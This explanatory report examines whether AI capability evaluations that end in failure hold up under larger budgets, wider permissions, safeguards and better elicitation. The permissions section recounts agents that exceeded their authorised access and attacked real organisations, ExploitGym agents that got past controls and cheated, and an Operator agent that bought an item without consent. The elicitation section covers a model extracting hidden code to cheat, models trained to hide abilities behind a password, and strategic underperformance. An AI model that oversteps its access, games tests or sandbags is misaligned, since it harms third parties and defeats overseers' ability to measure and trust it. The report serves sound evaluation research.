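It is unclear whether the budget explains why the three extra problems are missing from the score. All three cost more than $300 to solve, but Adamczewski and Bloom report that the failed benchmark attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. OpenAI had not yet published prices for the model, so Epoch metered its spending at the prices of an older one, which turned out to be about half as high.

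The model solved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Epoch did not count the solution because its $405 cost was over the limit. On problem 548, the benchmark attempt failed at a cost of at least $545 and a later attempt succeeded for $363, so luck or a change to the agent must have made the difference. Solving problem 571 cost $617, more than any failed benchmark attempt, so either the budget or luck could explain that success.

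Epoch attempted 56 of the other 63 problems between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, without success. This is weak evidence about any single problem. By the formula for repeated attempts, three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%, and five with a rate of up to 45%. A failure may also reflect the difficulty of writing the proof in Lean rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026 with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

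Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions refute any claim that the solved problems were beyond AI in general, but they do not show that GPT-6 Astra would have solved them with a larger budget, because OpenAI may have used a different model or method.

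### Reading a curve of success against budget

Evaluators can plot the share of attempts that succeed within a given budget. The six successful attempts at problem 74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. If Epoch had stopped each one at $100, two of the six would have succeeded. Four would have succeeded at $200, and all six at $300. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which is doubtful because it could see how much money it had left.

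A plateau, where the curve has stopped rising, supports a negative finding better than a curve that is still rising when the test ends. If a larger budget has already stopped producing successes, a shortage of tokens is a less plausible explanation for the remaining failures. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the curve is rising at the limit by

*g* = (*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

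where *y* is the score in percent. The result is the number of points that the score would gain from a tenfold increase in the budget if it went on rising at the same rate. If the score is 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, *g* is about 10. They treat a value below 1 as a plateau. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and so were all ten that UK AISI tested on its shorter security tasks at 50 million. The scores in these tests are lower bounds on what the models can do.

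A plateau can also come from the test itself, for example from a limit on the number of turns, a timeout or a scaffold that handles long conversations badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4 plateaued without feedback on its answers, but with feedback it was still improving at 5 million tokens. Plateaus also vary between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving.

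Studies also disagree about whether extra budget can do harm, partly because they score it differently. McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful once it produces a right answer, so their measured success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) ran each budget from scratch and found that agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved with a smaller budget, because the long conversation interfered with their reasoning. The second method matches the situation of a user who takes only the model's final answer.

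The result also depends on whether the budget goes into one long attempt or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but at the largest budgets, making one attempt ten times as long helped less than making ten separate attempts and keeping the best. Separate attempts have limits too. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the gains from repeated runs of GPT-5 had slowed enough after 32 runs to rule out that it would solve many more problems with another 100. That limit applied to the models of the time.

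A curve that stays at zero is the hardest to interpret. If Epoch had stopped all six successful attempts at problem 74 after $40, it would have recorded six failures and a flat curve. The invented test also produced a flat curve, with no successes in two million tokens. The formula above therefore gives *g* = 0, but this is not evidence that more tokens would be useless.

A record of partial progress is more informative. UK AISI scores The Last Ones by how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which shows whether the model is still advancing or stuck. Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low level within the tested budget, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as a limit of the model. The evaluator in the invented example could likewise note when each attempt first had code that ran, a classifier that trained and an accuracy close to the published one. If most attempts were still reaching new stages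 as they approached 2 million tokens, the evaluator should raise the limit before reporting a failure. If they all reached the terse step by 500,000 tokens and made no further progress, and a few trial runs with 20 million tokens did the same, the budget probably didn't cause the failure.

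## Does a failure under restricted permissions hold when permissions are widened?

If the invented model's code needs a missing library and its machine cannot reach the internet, a larger budget would not help. The evaluator would have to change what the system is allowed to access. Evaluations restrict a model in three main ways, any of which can make a capable model fail: limits on its access to networks, files or accounts, safeguards, and approval rules, which make it wait for a person's approval before it takes certain actions.

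### Access and authorisation

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's affordances, such as a network connection, from its permissions, meaning its authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. People often call both permissions. For example, a system may be able to open a social media site and read posts but have no permission to publish any. Another may have permission to publish but be unable to do so until someone gives it access to the site.

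By this definition, a model on a machine with no network connection lacks an affordance. If the machine had a connection but the evaluator told the model not to use it, the model would lack a permission. An instruction restricts a model only as long as the model follows it, so a failure that depends on the instruction is less certain to hold than one that depends on the missing connection.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to break into simulated networks and had more access than they were authorised to use. According to OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

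Granting one permission can also lead to others. For example, Stix and colleagues write that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate itself more computing resources or raise its own level of access. Permission to run any code can weaken a rule requiring approval, because the system can then act without its overseer's knowledge. Users may also widen permissions, and Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into doing so.

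Suppose the evaluator in the invented example connects the machine to the internet only so that the model can install the library. The same connection might let the model download the authors' original code or, if it can open a cloud account, use a machine with more memory. The evaluator meant to change one permission but has also changed the information and computing power available to the model. This is one reason Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances.

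### When the model lacks access to something it needs

A failure caused by limited access will probably disappear if the wider setting supplies what was missing and the model can do the rest. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models and data, includes an example from two months earlier. On May 8, 2026, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, which left the task "effectively blocked", though OpenAI had not meant to make it impossible. The restriction caused this failure, so the failure doesn't show how well the agent would have filled in the spreadsheet with access to the files.

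An evaluator can't assume that every failure on an isolated machine would become a success on a connected one. Five days later, an agent in another training experiment needed a protein database file. This agent had controlled internet access, but it tried several kinds of search without finding the file.

Access also comes in degrees. OpenAI designed its research environment so that some workloads would have no internet access, some could install software from an internal copy of public package collections, and some could read web content through a controlled cache. The evaluator in the invented example could add access in similar steps, because moving straight from no network to the full internet would not show what the model had been missing. If the model succeeded once it could install packages, the missing library was probably the obstacle. If it succeeded only once it could read the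 web, it probably needed information, such as an explanation of the terse step in the paper.

A success with wider access may not show the skill that the evaluator set out to test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the security benchmark that OpenAI was running when the incident occurred. During the incident, agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and most obtained correct answers by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether an agent had used the proper solution, so a higher score would not have been evidence that the models had learned to solve the tasks.

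With a network connection, the invented model might likewise download a classifier that the authors had already trained, run it once and save its accuracy. This would refute a claim that the system cannot obtain the published accuracy, but not a claim that the model cannot rebuild the classifier from the paper.

### When the system declines

Refusal training is a safeguard that changes the model itself, while classifiers are separate programs that check requests, reasoning or actions for signs of misuse. Each can work or fail independently of the other, so saying that an evaluator tested a model "without safeguards" is ambiguous.

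OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, used the model without production safeguards such as classifiers. The tests therefore measure refusal training but not the other safeguards a public user would encounter. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

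Refusals at that rate can hide much of a model's ability. A model's score is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. A model that refused 91.5% of a set of security tasks and solved half of the rest would score about 4%, the same as a model that attempted every task and solved 4% of them. The refusal rate can also vary between users, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

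OpenAI's tests of Astra show that a public product can refuse tasks the underlying model can do. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release refuses more advanced security tasks, including requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate that a security hole is usable. Yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known security holes. OpenAI notes that its published results reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue gives defenders wider access to the model's security capabilities. Refusals by the standard release are therefore no sign that the model lacks the ability, and are poor evidence of what customers with wider access could do.

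### Tests with safeguards switched off

Developers often switch safeguards off to measure ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of three Claude models without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse. The models still had their safety training, so they could refuse. UK AISI's July test covered seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. UK AISI states that these conditions do not reflect how the public gets frontier models.

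A helpful-only model has fewer restrictions still, because its developer has removed the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or never applied it. During the development of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions alongside versions with ordinary safety training and the final release candidate. If a helpful-only version fails a dangerous task, refusal is a much less likely explanation. But it differs slightly from the released model, and the difference in training could affect more than refusals. A finding is stronger if both the helpful-only version and the released model with its classifiers off attempt the task and fail.

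Anthropic's disclosure and UK AISI's incident report describe how the tests were configured, but neither compares success rates on the same tasks with safeguards on and off, so they don't show how much each safeguard lowers performance. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own. If so, a test of the public products would have missed actions that the underlying models could carry out.

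A negative finding from an outside tester is hard to interpret when the tester does not report the configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular concludes that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

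Irregular's description of its testing configuration covers the three sets of tests but not the safeguards or network access. The 86 successes suggest that safeguards did not block this kind of work altogether, but a reader can't tell whether Astra attempted every Elite challenge and failed, or refused some of them.

The protections on the target also matter. In one of the successes Irregular reported, Astra attacked a browser after Irregular had disabled its content sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Irregular notes that this attack alone would not fully compromise an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's own expert-led assessment, however, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser, including its sandbox. Irregular's result was correct for the attack it described, but it did not establish the limit of Astra's abilities.

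### When a person has to approve

An approval rule can stop a model that is both able and willing to do a task. Let *s* now be the success rate when the approver agrees to everything, *m* the number of actions that need approval and *q* the chance that the approver agrees to each. If the decisions are independent and one rejection ends the attempt, the success rate is

*p* = *s* × *q*^*m*.

With *s* = 80%, *q* = 90% and *m* = 10, the success rate falls to 28%. If nobody is there to answer, *q* is zero and so is *p*, however capable the model is. If the invented scaffold asked for approval before every long training job and the evaluator ran the attempts overnight, all 30 would fail, and the record would contain no information about *s*.

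The same rule can have different effects in different products. OpenAI deployed Astra with a monitor that pauses actions that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but in the API, which other software uses to call the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. An evaluator who tested the invented model through the API might therefore record a failure on a task that a Codex user could complete by approving the action.

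Whether a model finishes a task also depends on how it responds to a rejection. OpenAI tested what its models did after an automatic reviewer rejected an action. A model could end the run, look for a safer alternative, try a similar command again or try to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. A model that respects the decision and finds no safer alternative will leave the task unfinished. The developer wants this behavior, but it is no evidence that the model lacks the skill to do the task.

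Approval rules that exist only in a model's training are less dependable than rules enforced by software. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought an item although the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before purchases. If the scaffold had held back payment until the user agreed, the agent could not have completed the purchase without consent, even if it failed to ask. A finding that a system "cannot" act without approval needs to specify whether software enforces the rule or the model was only trained to follow it.

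### What an experiment on permissions would need

To measure the effect of a permission, an evaluator has to change only that permission. The 2026 incidents do not provide such a comparison. Anthropic cautions that its three incidents were not part of a controlled experiment, and they involved different models and tasks. UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks, with internet access enabled by design. Epoch AI's two runs of GPT-5 Pro on very hard mathematics differed in their scaffold as well as their tools.

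For the invented paper, the evaluator could run 60 new attempts and choose at random which 30 have a network connection. The model version, scaffold, token budget and machine would stay the same. As in the comparison of two scaffolds, five successes in one group and none in the other would make chance an implausible explanation. If the true success rate with a connection were 20%, there would be about a 75% chance of five or more successes in that group. At a true rate of 10%, the chance would be only about 18%, so the evaluator would need many more attempts to detect the effect.

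What the model believes about its permissions can matter as much as the permissions themselves. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it thinks they might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them otherwise. A better experiment would therefore have four groups:

| | Told that there is no network | Told that there is a network |
|---|---|---|
| **No network** | The original test | The model may waste tokens on failed downloads |
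| **Network available** | The model may never try to install the library | The model can plan to use the connection |

Comparing the two groups in the left column shows the effect of the connection when the model does not expect it, while the bottom row shows the effect of the information when the connection is there. If only the bottom-right group succeeded, the model would need both the connection and the knowledge that it had one.

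The same design works for other permissions. The evaluator could give half the attempts read-only access to the data folder and the other half permission to change files there. The scorer would have to check every group for copied answers, because wider access creates more ways to get a number without doing the work.

### Intended and actual permissions

An experiment of this kind is invalid if the supposedly isolated attempts have an internet connection. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that evaluations they had meant to isolate had connected to the internet. In UK AISI's incident, by contrast, the evaluators had enabled access on purpose.

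| Evaluation | Intended internet access | Actual internet access | Safeguards switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests with Irregular | None | Open, because of a misconfiguration | Classifiers and monitoring |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | None, apart from controlled access to software packages | Available to agents that got past the controls | Production classifiers, system prompts and automatic review |
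| UK AISI's simulated networks | Open | Open | Developers' cyber classifiers |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. This count covers only runs that led to an incident, so it does not show how many runs had an open connection. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the misconfiguration until July. For about three months, anyone who relied on the prompt to learn how the machines were configured would have believed they were offline.

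Such a mistake can make a negative finding stronger or weaker. Suppose the invented machine had a working connection during all 30 attempts. If the transcripts show that the model installed the library and still failed, the missing package cannot explain the failures, and the finding also applies to connected machines. If the model believed the prompt and never tried the connection, the failures are weak evidence about how a model would do if it knew it could go online.

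Errors in the setup can also restrict a model more than the evaluator intended. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. An agent that stayed within the scope and gave up would have failed because of the prompt. Configuration errors can affect published scores too. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on the HealthBench medical questions nineteen days after releasing the model's system card, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

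Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped it find its problem sooner. UK AISI discovered its incident after the fact, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It is now adding live monitoring of evaluations, and its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default.

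In the invented test, the evaluator could try to open an outside web page from the model's machine before the first attempt and after the last. The second check matters because permissions can change during a test, as they did at OpenAI. Even if both connections fail, the model might have a route the evaluator hadn't thought of, so the evaluator should also log all network traffic, including traffic to internal services that can reach the internet.

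## How do evaluators look for a better setting before they report a failure?

A change of scaffold, tools, budget or permissions can turn a failure into a success, so careful evaluators try to improve the configuration before they report that a model cannot do a task. This work, called elicitation, includes anything that gets better performance from a finished model, such as a clearer prompt, an extra tool or a little more training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measured and what better elicitation would have reached.

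The usual procedure is:

1. Run the model in a simple configuration to get a baseline.
2. Read the transcripts of failed attempts to find out why they failed.
3. Separate the faults that modest effort could fix from those that seem deeper.
4. Improve the prompt, scaffold or tools, checking each change on a development set, a group of tasks reserved for this purpose.
5. Score the final configuration once on a test set, made up of tasks that played no part in the search.

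The evaluator in the invented example has only one paper, so there are no others to use for improving the configuration before the test. The evaluator could collect 40 similar papers, use 30 to improve the configuration, and keep the other ten and the original paper for the final test.

### Why the development and test tasks must differ

Suppose the evaluator compares ten prompts on the same 20 papers, and the model would reproduce half of such papers whichever prompt it was given. If the results are independent, the scores will differ by luck, and the highest of the ten will average about 67%. On 20 new papers, the prompt with the highest score would average about 50%.

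An evaluator searching for a better setting can also put answers into the configuration, for example by reading the failures on the original paper and then using the prompt to explain the tersely described training step.

A prompt or scaffold that fits the development tasks too closely can inflate scores on those tasks and also make the model worse at others. This could produce a false negative finding, so it matters even to someone who mainly fears missing a dangerous ability. If a model does much better on the development set than on the test set, METR advises evaluators to also try a prompt or scaffold that fits the development set less closely.

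In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published shared guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance describes tuning on the data used for the reported result as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of tasks, with two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. These percentages are only a starting point, because the number of tasks in each set matters more.

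### METR's three kinds of failure

METR published guidelines for elicitation in March 2024. The aim is a test score that reflects what other people could plausibly get from the model with moderate effort, even if the evaluator has not done all of that work. Under them, evaluators first train the model at least lightly to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They then sort the remaining failures into three categories.

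Spurious failures have little to do with the model's ability, and each has a fix that works for almost every task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could make it careless on other tasks.

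METR allows a different response to each category. Applied to the invented test, the scheme would work roughly as follows.

| Why the attempt failed | Category | What the evaluator may do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rejected a correct answer | Spurious | Count the attempt as a success |
| The machine lacked a library that the task was meant to supply | Spurious | Install the library and rerun |
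| Careful checking used up the budget | Tradeoff | Correct it, or leave it after trying to fix it on the development set |
| The model misunderstood the terse step | Real | Normally leave it as a failure |

Evaluators work on all three kinds on the development set. They may move to the test set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major cause of the remaining failures. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important ones.

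METR suggests two signs that a failure is spurious and caused by a model's habits. An attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. The invented model's failures would be spurious if it stopped in most attempts to wait for a user's approval, but probably real if it misread the terse step differently each time.

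Correcting spurious failures in the final test differs from tuning on the test set, though it may look similar, because the corrections are for general faults and METR does not let evaluators use them to lower the total score. METR considers a significant fall in the score after such corrections to be evidence that someone has gamed the evaluation. METR also recommends that a third party read the transcripts to check how the evaluators classified the failures.

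When METR published the scheme, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories were natural groups, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Even a "real" failure does not prove that the model lacks an ability. METR lists insufficiently sophisticated scaffolding as a possible cause, so another team with a better scaffold might get the model to succeed.

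Sorting failures by cause can change an evaluation's result. In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes. Staff had read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the agent did not have. Leaving these tasks out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because staff had looked for faults only in failed runs, so a faulty task that the model passed by luck would have stayed in.

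Cheating is harder to classify because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, its standard practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often models cheat. An evaluator could therefore try clearer instructions on the development set before treating these attempts as evidence of inability.

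### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

UK AISI standardised its elicitation practice in 2025 because methods were inconsistent and often did not transfer between models and tasks. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's researchers use in areas such as cybersecurity and criminal misuse. Before a full experiment, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a pilot study. The checklist also covers fixing glaring failures, choosing suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats some of the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that will change with experience.

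Researchers at the institute report techniques that did not help as well as those that did, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. These records also make a negative finding easier to judge. If the invented evaluator reports that planning before execution, a larger budget and four rewritten prompts all failed, a reader learns much more than from a description of the final configuration alone.

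The 2026 network guidance builds on this protocol and refers evaluators to it. NAAIMES tells them to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the result, including for settings they discard. It also recommends starting with small runs and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the company hosting the model has set it up badly. The guidance is mainly for automated tests simpler than agent evaluations, though NAAIMES considers many of its practices suitable for agents too.

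Reading transcripts is laborious. In October 2026, UK AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. NAAIMES recommends checking a sample of any automated scan's results against human judgements.

### How much elicitation has added

UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would have. The gain varies widely, and METR's 2024 work on GPT-4 agents produced no statistically significant improvement.

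Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found one of the larger gaps between a simple scaffold and the best public one. Their simple scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a shell, Python and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

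Part of that gap came from tailoring scaffolds to the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues note that top scaffolds often use more computation and include prior knowledge about the test, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing test cases. An evaluator measuring the model's general ability to repair software could not assume that the whole gain would carry over to other code.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. Newer models turned out to need less help than the forecasts implied. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 76.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, 77.6% in OpenHands and 80.9% in the developer's own report. That range is about 4 points, compared with 33 in the forecasts.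 But it comes from only three scores, and mini-SWE-agent is not the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used.

Trying several scaffolds can also recover tasks that the best one misses. *ReCreate* (2026) compares one model in five scaffolds on a set of software issues. The model solved 184 issues in at least one scaffold, but only 147 in the best one. The other 37, or 20% of the 184, would have looked like limits of the model to someone who used only the best scaffold. The other four scaffolds each missed between 65 and 82.

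Liu and Han's reruns suggest that some of the 37 may have needed only another attempt. An evaluator would have to run the best scaffold five times to find out how much the other four added.

### Fine-tuning as elicitation

If better prompts and scaffolds do not help, an evaluator with enough access can fine-tune the model. For the invented task, the training data might be records of successful reproductions of other papers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how small a change to the model can be enough to elicit a latent capability.

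The experiment trained only a limited number of the model's weights, or parameters, chosen at random. It then compared the result with the original model and with a fully fine-tuned one. If their scores are *y*₀ and *y*(full), and the score after training *n* parameters is *y*(*n*), the share of the gap recovered is

(*y*(*n*) − *y*₀) / (*y*(full) − *y*₀).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the original model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If those scores were 20% and 80%, the first change would raise the original score to as much as 50% and the second to about 77%. Large models have billions of parameters, and a hundred seem too few to store a complex new skill. More likely, the model already had most of what it needed.

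Fine-tuning can also teach a new ability, because the training examples may contain the method that the model lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that higher accuracy alone cannot show whether training taught the model an ability or brought out one it already had. Before training, a model with a hidden ability may fail as often as a model without it.

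They propose measuring how much a model has to learn from the examples. Let ℓ*ᵢ* be the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and let *L* be the final model's average loss on new examples. Loss here is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions, so a more confident correct prediction has a lower loss. The excess description length is the sum

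EDL = Σ(ℓ*ᵢ* − *L*).

Two models might each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end with almost no loss. If one answers everything correctly after a single example, its EDL is about 1 bit, and it probably had the ability already. If the other improves slowly and its loss averages 0.3 bits per question during training, its EDL is about 300 bits, and it probably learned the ability from the examples.

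*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies this measure to several model families and kinds of task. It reports that revealing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that sometimes a single example is enough. The measure still requires care because a model may also improve quickly at first just by learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from acquiring an ability.

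If a model fails a task but succeeds after fine-tuning, how much that success undermines the negative finding depends on who can fine-tune the model. If the weights are public, users can fine-tune it themselves, so the success refutes a claim that they cannot get the model to do the task, whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. If users can only write prompts, success after fine-tuning on one or two examples is still a warning, because a good prompt might bring out the same ability. Success that takes thousands of examples is less worrying for that deployment.

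Researchers can test elicitation methods on a model whose abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. METR suggests a similar check on the whole evaluation procedure, because a search that misses a deliberately hidden ability could miss others. A model might also underperform strategically in a real test, so its score could stay low despite an otherwise thorough search.

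### When the search may stop

Suppose the invented evaluator has tried ten different configurations without success. Even if the evaluator had drawn them at random from the range and tested each one thoroughly, up to 26% of the range could still work, according to the formula for zero successes. Evaluators usually pick the configurations that seem most promising instead, which makes ten failures stronger evidence if their judgement is good. But if all ten configurations lack the same library, the tenth failure adds almost no evidence.

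Diminishing gains are a better reason to stop searching when the recent changes targeted different causes of failure. METR's rule of fixing the five most important causes limits the search, but fixing a sixth might still help. UK AISI's optstop tool ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money on repeated runs, but an evaluator can't tell from a precise estimate for one configuration whether to try another.

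Time also limits the search. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out its guidelines within a month. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon research, and less on the rest. METR treats the results as lower bounds, since more work might have raised them.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that any safety margin for later improvements is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result, because it can find what the first team missed. METR does not require evaluators to rule out every possible improvement, and it concedes that if a team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week.

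In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and one that summarises long conversations. Both appeared to do worse than METR's own scaffold, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI said it had shared with METR any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they work separately with different tools, because teams that use the same scaffold can miss the same fault.

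How much effort evaluators should make also depends on who will use the model. UK AISI considers how well different malicious users could apply elicitation techniques, what they know about the subject and how much computing power they have. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which would have more labour, and probably more skill, than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists. If the team could not get dangerous help from a model, the terrorists probably could not either.

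Redwood Research doubts that any developer's team could match the entire machine-learning research community's work on open models. Researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as these methods improve and restrict access if the result changes. If the weights are already public, a new evaluation can reveal the danger, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

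## When can a negative finding be carried to a setting that was not tested?

Suppose a company plans to build a research assistant on the invented model. The company reads that the model failed 30 times to reproduce the paper, and wants to know whether the assistant will fail too. Nobody has tested the assistant, so the company must infer its success rate from the original test and the differences between the two settings.

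### The premises of the inference

Let *U* be the upper bound on the success rate that the test supports, about 9.5% after 30 failures. As before, *c*₀ is the tested configuration, and *d* is the deployment setting. The success rate in deployment is also at most *U* if five premises hold.

1. The success rate in the tested configuration is at most *U*.
2. The deployment has no advantage over the test in its scaffold, tools, permissions, budget, number of attempts, model version or users.
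3. An advantage never lowers the success rate, or the evaluator has checked that it did not do so here.
4. The tasks in the test represent the use in question.
5. Nothing relevant changes during the period that the conclusion covers.

If the deployment has no advantage over the test and advantages never lower *p*, then *p*(*d*) ≤ *p*(*c*₀) ≤ *U*. The premises about tasks and time extend this result from one paper on the day of the test to the company's use. If the five premises were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance that all of them held would be 59%.

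Repeated, independent and correctly scored attempts support the bound. To check that the deployment has no advantage over the test, the company has to compare the two configurations part by part. Even the model version can be uncertain. In November 2025, while METR was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that one version was final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.

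Users are harder to compare because an automated test usually has none. A customer who understands the tersely described step could explain it to the assistant, giving the model help it didn't have in the test. Customers also add attempts, each of which gives the model another chance to succeed.

Carrying an upper bound from a test to a deployment that gives the model fewer advantages assumes that the extra advantages did not lower its score. This assumption can be false. In Starace's experiment, planning before execution lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 23 points, so an evaluator who had used only that scaffold would have set too low a bound for a product with a plain loop. Evaluators can reduce this risk by also testing some simpler configurations and carrying over the highest bound.

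Evaluators often use a proxy task, an easier or safer stand-in for the task they care about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that failure at a proxy is good evidence of inability when a model that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the real task. The evidence is weak if the model could do the real task another way. For example, if the proxy for finding errors in papers is rebuilding a classifier, a model that fails it might still find errors by checking the papers' arithmetic.

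### Four deployments of the invented model

| Deployment | How it differs from the test |
|---|---|
| Narrower | 1 million tokens per attempt instead of 2 million |
| Equal | No difference in the configuration |
| Wider | Network access |
| Open-ended | The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can choose the configuration |

The 9.5% bound also holds in the narrower deployment if the model works the same way under both token limits, because any attempt that succeeds within 1 million tokens would then also succeed within 2 million. But a model that can see its limit may choose a shorter method when the limit is lower, and that method may succeed more often. A few attempts at the lower limit would show whether the model changes its approach.

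Some deployments look narrower than the test but aren't. Suppose the company removes the shell and has the assistant write code for customers to run themselves. The model has lost a tool, but a customer's computer may have the missing library, and the customer can report errors back. The company would need a new test that includes people.

If the test used a configuration equal to the customers', the company no longer has to argue about whether one system has an advantage. But the bound still applies only to one attempt at one paper, and customers will make many attempts and bring other papers.

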